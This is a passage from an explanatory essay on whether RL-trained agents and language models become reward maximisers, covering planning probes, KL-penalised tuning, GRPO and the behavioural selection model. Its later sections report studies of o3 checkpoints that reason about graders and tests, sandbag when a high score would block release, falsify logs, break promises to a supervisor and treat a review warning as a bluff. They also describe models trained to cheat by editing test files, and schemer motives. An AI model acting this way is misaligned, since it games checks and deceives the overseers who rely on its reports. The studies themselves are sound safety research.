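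A benefit from waiting doesn't prove that the network forms plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans directly. A probe is a simple formula, fitted separately, that predicts some fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, their probes predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes predicted these far more accurately from the network's internal numbers than from the picture of the board alone.

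The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed if they proved impossible. When the researchers made the network wait five steps, its predictions became more accurate as it kept calculating.

To test whether these plans affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The researchers changed its internal numbers so that the probes would read "never" on squares along the short route and the correct direction at the start of the long one. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using random probes. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

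| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random probes varied widely, but the trained probes did better in every layer. Changing the plan changed the network's actions, often for a whole level. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can produce planning without a programmed search algorithm.

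### How the network chooses between plans

Probes show that a network contains a plan, but not how the network makes it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used the network's weights to work out much of how it plans. They could also read the plan from the network's channels without probes. For example, a high number on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

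Fifty-nine of the network's 96 channels hold parts of the plan. When the researchers repeatedly erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the memory of the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan channels explains only part of the difference.

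The network starts with short pieces of route next to boxes and targets, and its weights extend them square by square. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase dead ends. If two routes lead a box in different directions from the same square, the one with the higher number there suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of this method in four other networks they had trained separately. They also enabled a network trained on 10-by-10 boards to solve a 40-by-40 level by multiplying the weights that extend routes by 1.4.

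The numbers along a route work somewhat like estimates of value, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they don't match the reward. In this version of the game each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a maximiser choosing between two otherwise equal routes should prefer the shorter. The plan channels don't record a route's length. The network usually picks the shorter route because a shorter route takes fewer rounds of calculation to connect a box to a target, and the network tends to take the first route that connects. Taufeeque and colleagues used this knowledge to make the network take the longer of two routes.

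Training exerted little pressure to correct this. A four-step detour lowers the reward by only 0.4, compared with the 10 that Guez and colleagues' agents earned for finishing a level, and the shorter route normally wins the race anyway.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser, a term from 2019 for a trained system that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. Their evidence that it plans is very good. Their evidence that its goal differs from its reward is weaker, because the only difference they found is in how it treats length. Putting boxes on targets always earned reward in training, and these experiments didn't separate the two, whereas Langosco and colleagues did separate the coin from the end of the level.

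As far as anyone has found, the network isn't an explicit expected utility maximiser either. Sokoban involves no chance, so the network doesn't need to weigh outcomes by probability, and it chooses between routes without adding up their rewards and penalties. It also has a critic, which Taufeeque and colleagues think estimates future reward by counting the squares on the planned routes. That count would reflect route length, which the planner doesn't use. As in CoinRun, the network seems to choose its actions by something other than its estimate of future reward.

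## Language models trained to predict text and tuned on human ratings

The agents in mazes and puzzle games learned from reward, but DragonGod was thinking mainly of language models, which are first trained to predict text, without any reward. Developers then tune them on people's ratings of the models' answers, which introduces a reward. How strongly this tuning favours maximising depends largely on how far it lets the model move from its original behaviour.

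### What text prediction rewards

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. With the standard loss, $-\ln q$ for a token that the model gave probability $q$, the average loss for any given beginning of a text is

$$L(q) = -\sum_x p(x)\,\ln q(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is how often token $x$ follows that beginning and $q(x)$ is the model's probability for it. Statisticians call this average the cross-entropy.

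Suppose "the coin landed on" is followed by "heads" 60% of the time and "tails" 40% of the time. A model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67. The average loss is 0.69 if the model gives "heads" 0.5, and 0.98 if it gives "heads" 0.9, because it then does very badly whenever the next word is "tails".

Matching the true frequencies always gives the lowest loss. To see why, we can split the loss into two sums:

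$$L(q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{1}{p(x)} + \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The first sum depends only on the text, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore describes ordinary text training as minimising the model's divergence from its training text.

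Someone who earned a point for each correct guess about a coin that lands heads 60% of the time would always guess "heads" and be right 60% of the time. A language model that assigns "heads" a probability of 60% and "tails" 40%, and draws tokens according to those probabilities, would guess "tails" 40% of the time and be right in only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of cases.

We could still call a perfect predictor an expected utility maximiser if its only actions are the probabilities it gives and its utility is the negative of its loss. The same description fits a weather forecaster who is paid more for accurate probabilities, and it doesn't help us predict what effects the model's writing will have.

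### Why the effects of the output don't count

When a model is trained to predict text, the text has already been written. Whatever probabilities the model gives for the next token, it then receives the actual token and predicts the one after that.

During training, a model can't make its task easier by ending stories early, even though the words after "The End" are easy to predict. The story continues as its author wrote it, whatever the model predicts. If the author didn't end the story there, giving "The End" a high probability only raises the loss. In the two-pull gambling game, by contrast, trying machine B first was worthwhile because of what it made possible on the next pull.

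The model produces its own text only when a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, adds the token to the text and runs the model again. Training on text prediction alone never adjusts the weights according to the effects of that text.

Over several generations of models, training on text could indirectly favour whatever succeeds in spreading its own output. *Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* describes a model that finds a very good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from a chatbot and repeat it in papers and blogs, which developers then use to train the next model. If that model produces the explanation by the same mechanism, training will strengthen the mechanism. But this process favours text that people like to copy, which needn't come from a model that predicts and values the effects of its writing. The loss in each round also still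 rewards only matching the text.

### Models as simulators

In 2022, a forum writer who goes by janus proposed calling these models simulators. janus compares the trained model to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to the things that move according to those laws. The laws of physics determine how both a rock and a person move, but only the person has goals. If a prompt describes a smuggler who has to get dangerous cargo across several borders, the model may write a sensible plan involving bribes and visas. It could just as well write the part of a border guard trying to stop the smuggler.

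janus's general claim is that a model trained only to predict can imitate an agent with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own abilities. Reducing the loss doesn't necessarily make the imitated agents more skilful. Given the first half of a beginner's chess game, a good predictor should expect blunders. Given the first half of a grandmaster's game, it should expect strong moves. A program that maximised its chance of winning would play strong moves in both.

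According to janus, a utility function is a poor description of the text these models learn from. People seldom choose the best way to achieve their goals, and different writers want incompatible things. Much of the text, such as the year in a timestamp, isn't an attempt to achieve anything. Where the next token is uncertain, the loss is lowest when the model spreads probability over several tokens, while a maximiser has no need to become more random when it is unsure.

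Some people see the model as an agent whose only goal is to play its roles well. janus points out that such an agent should try to make text easier to predict, improve its own predictions and avoid being switched off. Training on fixed text rewards none of this. In long use of GPT-3, though without a controlled test, janus had noticed no evidence of a single agent behind the roles.

If janus is right, a language model may choose actions by their expected value while it imitates a character who does so, and stop when the context changes. On this view, the goal belongs to the character, and the prompt largely determines which character the model imitates. Such a model fails the third test for a maximiser, which is to keep favouring the same outcomes when circumstances change.

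### Whether human ability limits a text predictor

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He was responding to the term "simulator" and to the idea that a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the writers.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. A person can write "8633, 89, 97" by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model that has seen only "8633" has to factor it to predict what follows, and for large numbers this is vastly harder than multiplication. A model reading a scientific paper has to predict the results, which the researchers only had to observe and write down. A model also has to predict each word of a text in an instant, though the author may have revised the text for days.

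Yudkowsky also distinguishes making errors from predicting them. An actress who knows someone well can predict and act out their mistakes without being prone to them herself. He concludes that models trained on text face a harder task than being human, and that it would be surprising if they thought as people do.

Readers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* mostly accepted that the loss keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability, but some disputed its comparison between predicting text and being human. They argued that people also face tasks they can't do perfectly, such as anticipating everything they are about to see. They thought the fair comparison was between particular levels of performance at each task, and that predicting text perfectly is obviously harder than coping with life as well as a typical person does. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that the task doesn't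 stop at human ability.

Another reader objected that training can favour accurate predictions without giving the model a goal of predicting accurately. Turner makes the same point about reward. Yudkowsky's examples therefore bear on how capable a text predictor could become, not on whether it would maximise anything.

They also concern the best possible predictor, which training may never find. Suppose one token in a billion comes from a list of factored numbers, and factoring them correctly would lower the loss on those tokens by 10. The average loss would fall by only 0.00000001. Training favours this ability, but so weakly that almost any other improvement would lower the loss more.

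### Where the models' abilities come from

A reader commenting on DragonGod's post attributed language models' abilities to imitation. The reader thought imitation could let a model match the best human at every task, which no single person can do, but not far exceed that level.

DragonGod preferred to ask how much ability a system needs to become very good at a task. Noughts and crosses requires little, so even unlimited training on it would produce a weak system. Go requires much more, but that ability is specific to Go. DragonGod believed that predicting varied text requires general intelligence.

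Another participant offered a counterexample to the claim that ability comes from imitation. Models trained on protein sequences learn to predict proteins, though no person wrote those sequences. The first reader answered that evolution produced them by keeping what worked. In a longer essay, *Where do you get your capabilities from?*, the same reader argued that every known source of ability either selects things by their results or copies from something that already has the ability. The protein example fits this account if copying includes learning from anything that evolution has shaped, but copying in that broad sense no longer implies a limit near human ability.

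*The Limit of Language Models* gives the opposing case in more detail. Human writing includes log files, databases and records of experiments as well as conversations and opinions, so predicting it well means learning about the world that produced it. A good enough model could also combine facts that no person has brought together. The essay concludes that text prediction could in principle lead to superintelligence, but also notes that much of what people know how to do has never been written down. Text might also fit several different accounts of the world equally well, and a particular network might fall far short of what its training data allow.

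The dispute continued in February 2026 under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence. Its author imagines a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people who spend a month learning category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The author argues that the model would learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet. If many such models were sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. The author claims that only testing ideas by their results would be reliable, and that the influence of human writing would fade as the models learned more from these tests.

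One commenter replied that people also invent new fields, so a model that can't is imitating people badly. On this view, a better imitation would include the way people pursue results and the social instincts that restrain them.

The most capable models of 2026 can't settle the argument about text prediction alone, because developers also train them on task outcomes. 

### Tuning on ratings

A model trained only to predict text may answer a question, or it may add more questions of the same kind. To make it answer helpfully, developers use preference tuning, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Korbak and colleagues describe it, people choose the text they prefer from each pair. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each text a score. They then train the language model to write texts that score highly. In some versions,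 a language model rather than a person judges the answers.

Tuning on human ratings adds the single scale of value that text prediction lacked, though it may not be any one person's scale. In two well-known experiments, raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. The reward model turns their conflicting judgements into one number per answer, so it ranks every pair of answers, even those the raters would disagree about.

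Raters also score answers, not what happens when someone follows them. If a model recommends a dangerous way to clean an oven, the raters don't try it. *Where do you get your capabilities from?* points out that they work out that it would do harm and mark the answer down. The raters do most of the weighing of consequences, and the model can score well just by learning which answers they approve of.

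### The penalty for drifting

If training only maximised the expected score, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer, as an expected utility maximiser over answers would. Korbak and colleagues explain that this is a problem even when the scores are perfect, because a model that knows the best possible story should still be able to write others. In practice, language models trained this way for tasks such as translation and summarising became repetitive and less fluent.

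The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the tuned model's probability of giving answer $x$, $\pi_0(x)$ is the original model's, and $r(x)$ is the reward. The second sum is the KL divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets how much it counts. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy is

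$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Substituting this formula into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi^*(x)}$$

The first term is fixed, and the second is a divergence, which is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same result for an agent's whole run through a task, so the result doesn't depend on the model giving a single answer.

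Suppose a question has three possible answers, with these original probabilities and rewards:

| Answer | Original probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 | Best policy, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 28% | 0.2% | 0% |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 38% | 5% | 0% |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 34% | 95% | 100% |

With $\beta$ at 1, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by $e$, or about 2.7. Answer C has the highest reward, but B is the most likely because the original model gave it three times the probability of C. With $\beta$ at 0.25, each point multiplies the weight by about 55, and C is by far the most likely.

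Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the starting belief and the reward as evidence. For example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy produces the same distribution of texts as the original model with its offensive texts removed. They argue that this interpretation explains the method's success better than reward maximisation does, because training on reward without the penalty degrades the model, and other ways of matching a target distribution work well without reinforcement learning.

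This interpretation fits the view of a tuned model as a simulator. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* describes ChatGPT as a simulator that now plays a character called the Helpful, Harmless, and Honest Assistant. The formula is consistent with this view because it raises the probability of texts the original model could already produce. But it doesn't show how the network produces those texts, and a network could reach the same probabilities by calculating which answer raters would prefer.

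### Why the best policy prefers a mixture

The penalty makes the tuning objective differ from expected utility in a precise way. We can calculate the objective for a model that always gives the same answer and compare it with the best mixture:

| Policy | Objective, β = 1 | Objective, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | −0.51 | −0.13 |
| Always B | −0.20 | 0.70 |
| Always C | −0.30 | 1.42 |
| Original model | 0.50 | 0.50 |
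| Best mixture | 0.77 | 1.44 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the best mixture scores far higher than any single answer. No expected utility maximiser over answers could rank the options this way, because the expected utility of a mixture is an average of the utilities of its answers and can't exceed the highest of them. Strictly preferring the mixture to every answer in it violates the independence axiom.

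Korbak and colleagues note that we can still write the objective as an expected reward by including the penalty in the reward. The reward for an answer then becomes

$$r(x)+\beta\ln\pi_0(x)-\beta\ln\pi(x)$$

which falls as the model gives that answer more often. At the best mixture with $\beta$ at 1, all three answers have an adjusted reward of 0.77, so there is nothing to gain by shifting probability from one to another. Thornley's DReST reward produces random choices by a similar method, since it pays less for a run length that the agent has chosen often. In both cases, a utility function fits only if the outcome includes how often the system makes each choice, as well as the choice itself.

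The difference disappears as $\beta$ shrinks. At $\beta = 0.25$, the best mixture beats always giving C by only 0.014, and at 0.1 it gives C more than 99.9% of the time. AlphaZero's search similarly balances high values against the network's initial move probabilities, but its penalty shrinks automatically as the search gets longer, whereas developers choose $\beta$ in preference tuning.

A small $\beta$ also makes errors in the reward more dangerous. Suppose the original model gives a fourth answer, a strange piece of text, a probability of one in a billion, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 5. With $\beta$ at 1, the best policy almost never produces it. With $\beta$ at 0.25, it appears about 0.15% of the time, and with $\beta$ at 0.1, nearly always. Maximising a score favours answers that the score mistakenly rates highly. The penalty counters this by keeping the tuned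 model away from answers that were very unlikely under the original model.

### How much the penalty matters in practice

These formulas describe the best policy for the objective, and real tuning usually stops before reaching it. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicitly penalising drift often made little difference compared with stopping training once the model had drifted a certain distance. In one experiment, the penalty yielded more measured reward for the same amount of drift, but no more of what the developers really wanted. Proximal policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, also limits how far the model moves at each step, but many small steps can still add up to a large change.

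A tuned model can therefore stay close to its original behaviour even when $\beta$ is zero, if training was short. Its spread of choices would then be left over from text prediction, and further training would keep reducing it, whereas with a penalty the objective itself favours a spread.

It is unclear how widely developers still use the penalty. The objective DeepSeek published for its R1 model in 2025 includes one, but the companies behind the most capable models disclose few such details. A published value of $\beta$ would also be hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$.

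*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* questions whether light tuning can restrain a model that keeps learning from results. Training a model to say it will be honest works because, in human writing, people who say so usually are. The further the weights move from what they learned from that writing, the less reason there is to expect the model's behaviour to match its words. If a fixed judge is used to correct the model, strong training against the judge teaches the model to exploit the judge's mistakes, while weak training may not reverse the drift. A more optimistic commenter put the chance that continued training and prompting would preserve a model's good character at above 50%.

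## Language models trained on automatically graded tasks

Preference tuning rewards a language model for answers that people like, whether or not anyone acts on them. Developers now add a training stage that rewards the model for results on tasks such as repairing a program or solving a maths problem. A grader, which may be a program or another model, scores each attempt. One reader of DragonGod's post thought that a system far more capable than people would have to choose its actions for their consequences. A language model seems most likely to learn to do this from training on graded tasks.

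### How one update works

DeepSeek trained R1 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares their scores. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) gives the formula for how much attempt $i$, with score $r_i$, counts in the update:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

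$G$ is the number of attempts, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely their scores vary.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a programming task and two pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each pass a weight of about +1.73 and each failure a weight of about −0.58. The algorithm makes the tokens of the passing attempts more likely and those of the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these weights. This is the policy-gradient update from the maze and puzzle games, with the group's average in place of the critic's estimate.

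*Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that every token in an attempt gets the same number. If the model follows a wrong idea, notices the mistake and then passes, the update strengthens the wrong idea along with the recovery. Over many attempts, training favours useful steps because they appear more often in attempts that pass. It also reinforces successful cheating, because a model that passes by editing the tests gets the same +1.73 as one that repairs the program.

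According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails. If only one attempt in eight had passed, that attempt would have counted for +2.65. With large groups, and leaving aside other details of the algorithm, training pushes up $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ for each task instead of $p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of passing. Raising one task's pass rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising another's from 50% to 51%, though both add the same amount to the average score. So the algorithm doesn't exactly maximise expected reward across tasks when it includes this division, which some developers leave out.

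On any one task, the training objective always favours a higher chance of passing. Apart from any penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy therefore maximises expected utility, where a pass has utility 1 and a failure has utility 0. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that the model can still move far from where it started over thousands of training steps.

Suppose a model is repairing a program and can't see all the tests. A small patch has a 60% chance of passing. A rewrite would have an 80% chance if the model finished it, but there is a 40% chance that the model will run out of space first, so the rewrite's overall chance is 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. A model that weighs these chances will choose the patch, but so will one that always chooses small patches out of habit. The two earn different rewards only if a rewrite is the better choice on some tasks.

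It is hard to find reliable figures for how much of a leading model's training this stage takes up. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift towards reinforcement learning, after years in which most progress came from scaling up text prediction. But *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, calls the data on scaling reinforcement learning thin. In an Epoch AI newsletter, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that the AI company Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on training environments in the following year.

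### Different motives with the same score

In 2025 Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, a way to predict which motives training will produce. A motive here is any pattern in a network's calculations that steers its choices. Training strengthens a motive when it leads to behaviour that earns reward. So we should expect a trained model to have the motives that training strengthens most and that are still present when people use the model.

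Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, in which Mallen develops the idea, describes three families of motives that could all produce nearly the best possible behaviour in training:

- Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or something closely tied to it such as being chosen for use, for its own sake.
- Schemers pursue something that being chosen would make possible, such as long-term power, and earn reward as a means to it.
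- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, such as making tests pass and pleasing the user, which together earn just as much.

If all three repair a program in the same way, they get the same score, and the update strengthens whichever motive led to the repair. The result of training then depends on which motives are easiest for the network to learn. Fitness-seekers and schemers have an advantage because each has a single goal that applies to every task, so every task can strengthen it. But a schemer also has to work out that earning reward serves its long-term aim. That step never changes its behaviour in training, so it might disappear, leaving a fitness-seeker. Mallen thinks it is far from certain that training will produce fitness-seekers.

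A kludge closely resembles the collection of habits that DragonGod expected. An ideal fitness-seeker or schemer would be close to an expected utility maximiser. If the behavioural selection model is right, training on graded tasks can reward maximisers as highly as any other model and still not favour them over a good enough kludge.

Fitness-seekers also come in several kinds. One wants reward in the current episode (the set of actions that share a reward). Another cares only about the reward that follows its present action. These two behave identically in training if the only reward comes at the end of an attempt. A third wants influence over what the model does once people are using it, and would give up reward to get it.

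Details of the algorithm can affect which of these motives does best. Many algorithms limit how much one update can change the probability of an action, usually to around 20%. Past that limit, extra reward brings no extra strengthening, so a motive that led the model to take big risks for enormous rewards would do worse than one that led it to treat all large rewards as about equally good. GRPO scores each attempt against the others in its group, and this would favour an attempt that sabotaged the others. If one of the two passing attempts in the earlier example had made the other fail, its own score would have risen from +1.73 to +2.65. So even a model that cared only about being strengthened would not necessarily maximise expected reward.

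Critics of the behavioural selection model object that it leaves out reflection. A model that can think for a long time about what it wants, or exchange ideas with other copies of itself, may end up with motives that training never selected. Mallen accepts this and says reflection might be the main influence on an AI's motives. *Fitness-Seekers* gives two reasons why reward-seeking might not survive reflection. "Reward" is a poor guide in unfamiliar situations, such as having full control over one's own reward. A model also has little reason to preserve a goal that ends with the current episode, whereas even a weak long-term goal gives it a reason to preserve that goal. One defence of the maximiser model held that reflection would turn a jumble of habits into a maximiser. Even if it did, we couldn't infer the maximiser's utility function from its training reward.

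### Whether hard tasks teach a model to want things

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that sufficiently impressive AI systems will tend to want things. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 3* define a system as wanting something if it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. The system need not feel anything, just as the chess computer Deep Blue had no passion for chess.

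Yudkowsky and Soares start from what hard tasks require. Nobody can list in advance all the obstacles to curing a disease or building a large program, so a fixed routine won't succeed. A successful system has to notice when its approach is failing and find another way to the same outcome. Training on hard tasks strengthens whatever enables it to do so. Evolution worked in a similar way. *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* argues that it was no fluke that people ended up with many desires they doggedly pursue, though the specific way people desire things may have been a fluke.

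*More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* argues that good predictors tend to agree, because they are all predicting the same world, but that two systems that steer equally well may steer towards different outcomes. It doesn't claim that training determines which outcomes a system will steer towards.

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that text prediction alone would eventually produce steering. In *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?* they suggest that a good predictor would have to steer its own attention towards the most relevant parts of a problem. This is plausible, but that steering happens inside the network, and training on fixed text doesn't reward a model for changing anything outside it.

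The best reply is that hard tasks train a system to steer towards a goal, but not necessarily the same goal every time. A language model might work persistently to repair a program in one conversation and to prove a theorem in the next, taking its goal from the prompt each time. The robot in *V-JEPA 2* similarly changes its goal when it receives a new picture of the desired result. An expected utility maximiser needs a single scale of value that covers all its choices. Graded tasks reward a model for reaching each task's goal, but they don't reward it for carrying a goal from one task to another unless the tasks are linked.

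Soares acknowledged part of this in an earlier essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, which says that a system can be partly goal-oriented without being maximally so. He claims that systems will steer more consistently the more their success depends on making and revising long plans. The reply is therefore most convincing for short tasks. To do well at a task that lasts for weeks and involves hundreds of smaller decisions, a model has to weigh those decisions against each other for the sake of one outcome. Companies that want to sell agents have a reason to train models on such tasks.

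Different tasks are also alike in that a grader scores each one. A model could therefore pursue the same goal in all of them by seeking whatever the grader rewards.

### Reasoning about graders in o3's training

The most detailed evidence about this comes from one training run of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. This part of o3's training rewarded it for solving tasks and came before any safety training. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and published their findings in March 2026 as *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*.

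Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. At the start of this stage, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2% of its answers on such tests. By the end, the share had risen to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the increase was specific to alignment tests.

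The researchers also measured a broader habit they call metagaming, reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the task's scenario. It became more common in both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning's length hardly changed. The model also searched its computer environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

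In one version of a test, the model learns that a high score on a set of questions will stop the company from releasing it, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In another version, a low score will stop the release. As training went on, the model reasoned more often about being tested, but only in the first version. This reasoning therefore seems to depend on what is at stake, and isn't just a phrase that training has made more common.

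A model that reasons about its grader may not act on its conclusions. In one test, the model could misreport its answers to a safety board. Over training, it reasoned more and more about oversight and reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. Elsewhere, the written reasoning was so convoluted that the researchers couldn't tell whether the model believed it was in a test.

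Safety training reduced metagaming from 54.9% of answers to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%, in a test where the model has to choose between falsifying logs and accepting a penalty. The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to be honest for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. But in the test that rewards answering badly on purpose, safety training increased metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

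*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tested the same model on a much simpler problem. The user asks for an odd or an even number, but a stray field in the prompt hints that the other kind will earn a reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the finished o3. It followed the hint when the field was called "score" or "grade", but not when it was called "cost" or "loss", so it was responding to what the label meant. It even followed hints written in Brainfuck, a programming language that is very hard to read.

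The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that doing so would be misaligned and that nobody wanted it. When the prompt warned that a person would review its reasoning, the model sometimes reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To find out whether a model's beliefs about its grader cause its behaviour, we need to change the beliefs and see whether the behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with checkpoints from the same o3 run in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. This definition excludes an agent that earns reward without thinking about it, as Turner's rubbish-collecting robot might.

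Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and training manuals. One copy's documents indicated that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents indicated the reverse. None of the documents showed a model acting on this information. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks.

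In a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, they call the resulting difference in behaviour the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

$R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$, in this case comprehensions. $G$ is what the grader rewards, and $D$ is what the users or developers prefer. If the first copy used comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap would be 80 percentage points. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both $G$ and $D$, and negative for a model that followed $D$ instead of $G$.

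The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences. Otherwise, a helpful model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Models reasoned this way in early experiments that described only one party's preference. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must agree, and used them. The team implanted the beliefs through training because a model might disbelieve a statement in its prompt or recognise it as a test.

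Højmark and colleagues measured four o3 checkpoints on 14 programming tests, using three features of coding style. On average, the gap between the grader and each of the other parties grew during training. The gap between two parties changed little when neither was the grader, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences. The growth was clear for short Python tasks but weaker and less certain for some longer ones. The researchers don't know why, but the model may have recalled the implanted beliefs less often on those longer tasks.

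Coding style is harmless, so they also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy's documents indicated that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy's indicated the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Breaks promise, grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
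|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before reading any documents, so its dishonesty didn't come from the belief that the grader rewards finishing. The opposite belief made it honest, as though it had previously assumed that the grader rewarded finishing. The difference also grew from the earlier checkpoint to the late one in the log falsification test.

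Changing a model's beliefs about its grader tests whether its behaviour depends on those beliefs. A fixed habit of breaking promises would have produced the same behaviour in both copies. The late checkpoint instead behaved differently when its beliefs about reward changed, as a maximiser would. However, it could do this by following a simple rule, "do what the grader rewards", without weighing any probabilities.

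### Whether the measurement can be trusted

The team also tried the method on models whose motives they partly knew. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided most strongly with the party it had learned to please. On the other three tests, the user-pleasing copy leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

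A better check came from two models that Redwood Research had separately trained to pass programming tests by any means. Both had learned to cheat by changing the files that contained the tests. On short Python tasks, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi had learned to cheat less strongly. The documents never mentioned the cheats, so training on one way of exploiting a grader seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

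The o3 results come from a single training run, and most of the tests are short programming tasks. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways. The team needed many attempts to get the method working, so finding no gap in a new model wouldn't show that the model doesn't seek reward. But a faulty method could produce the increase only if it affected the early and late checkpoints differently, and the explanations of this kind that the team checked didn't account for the increase.

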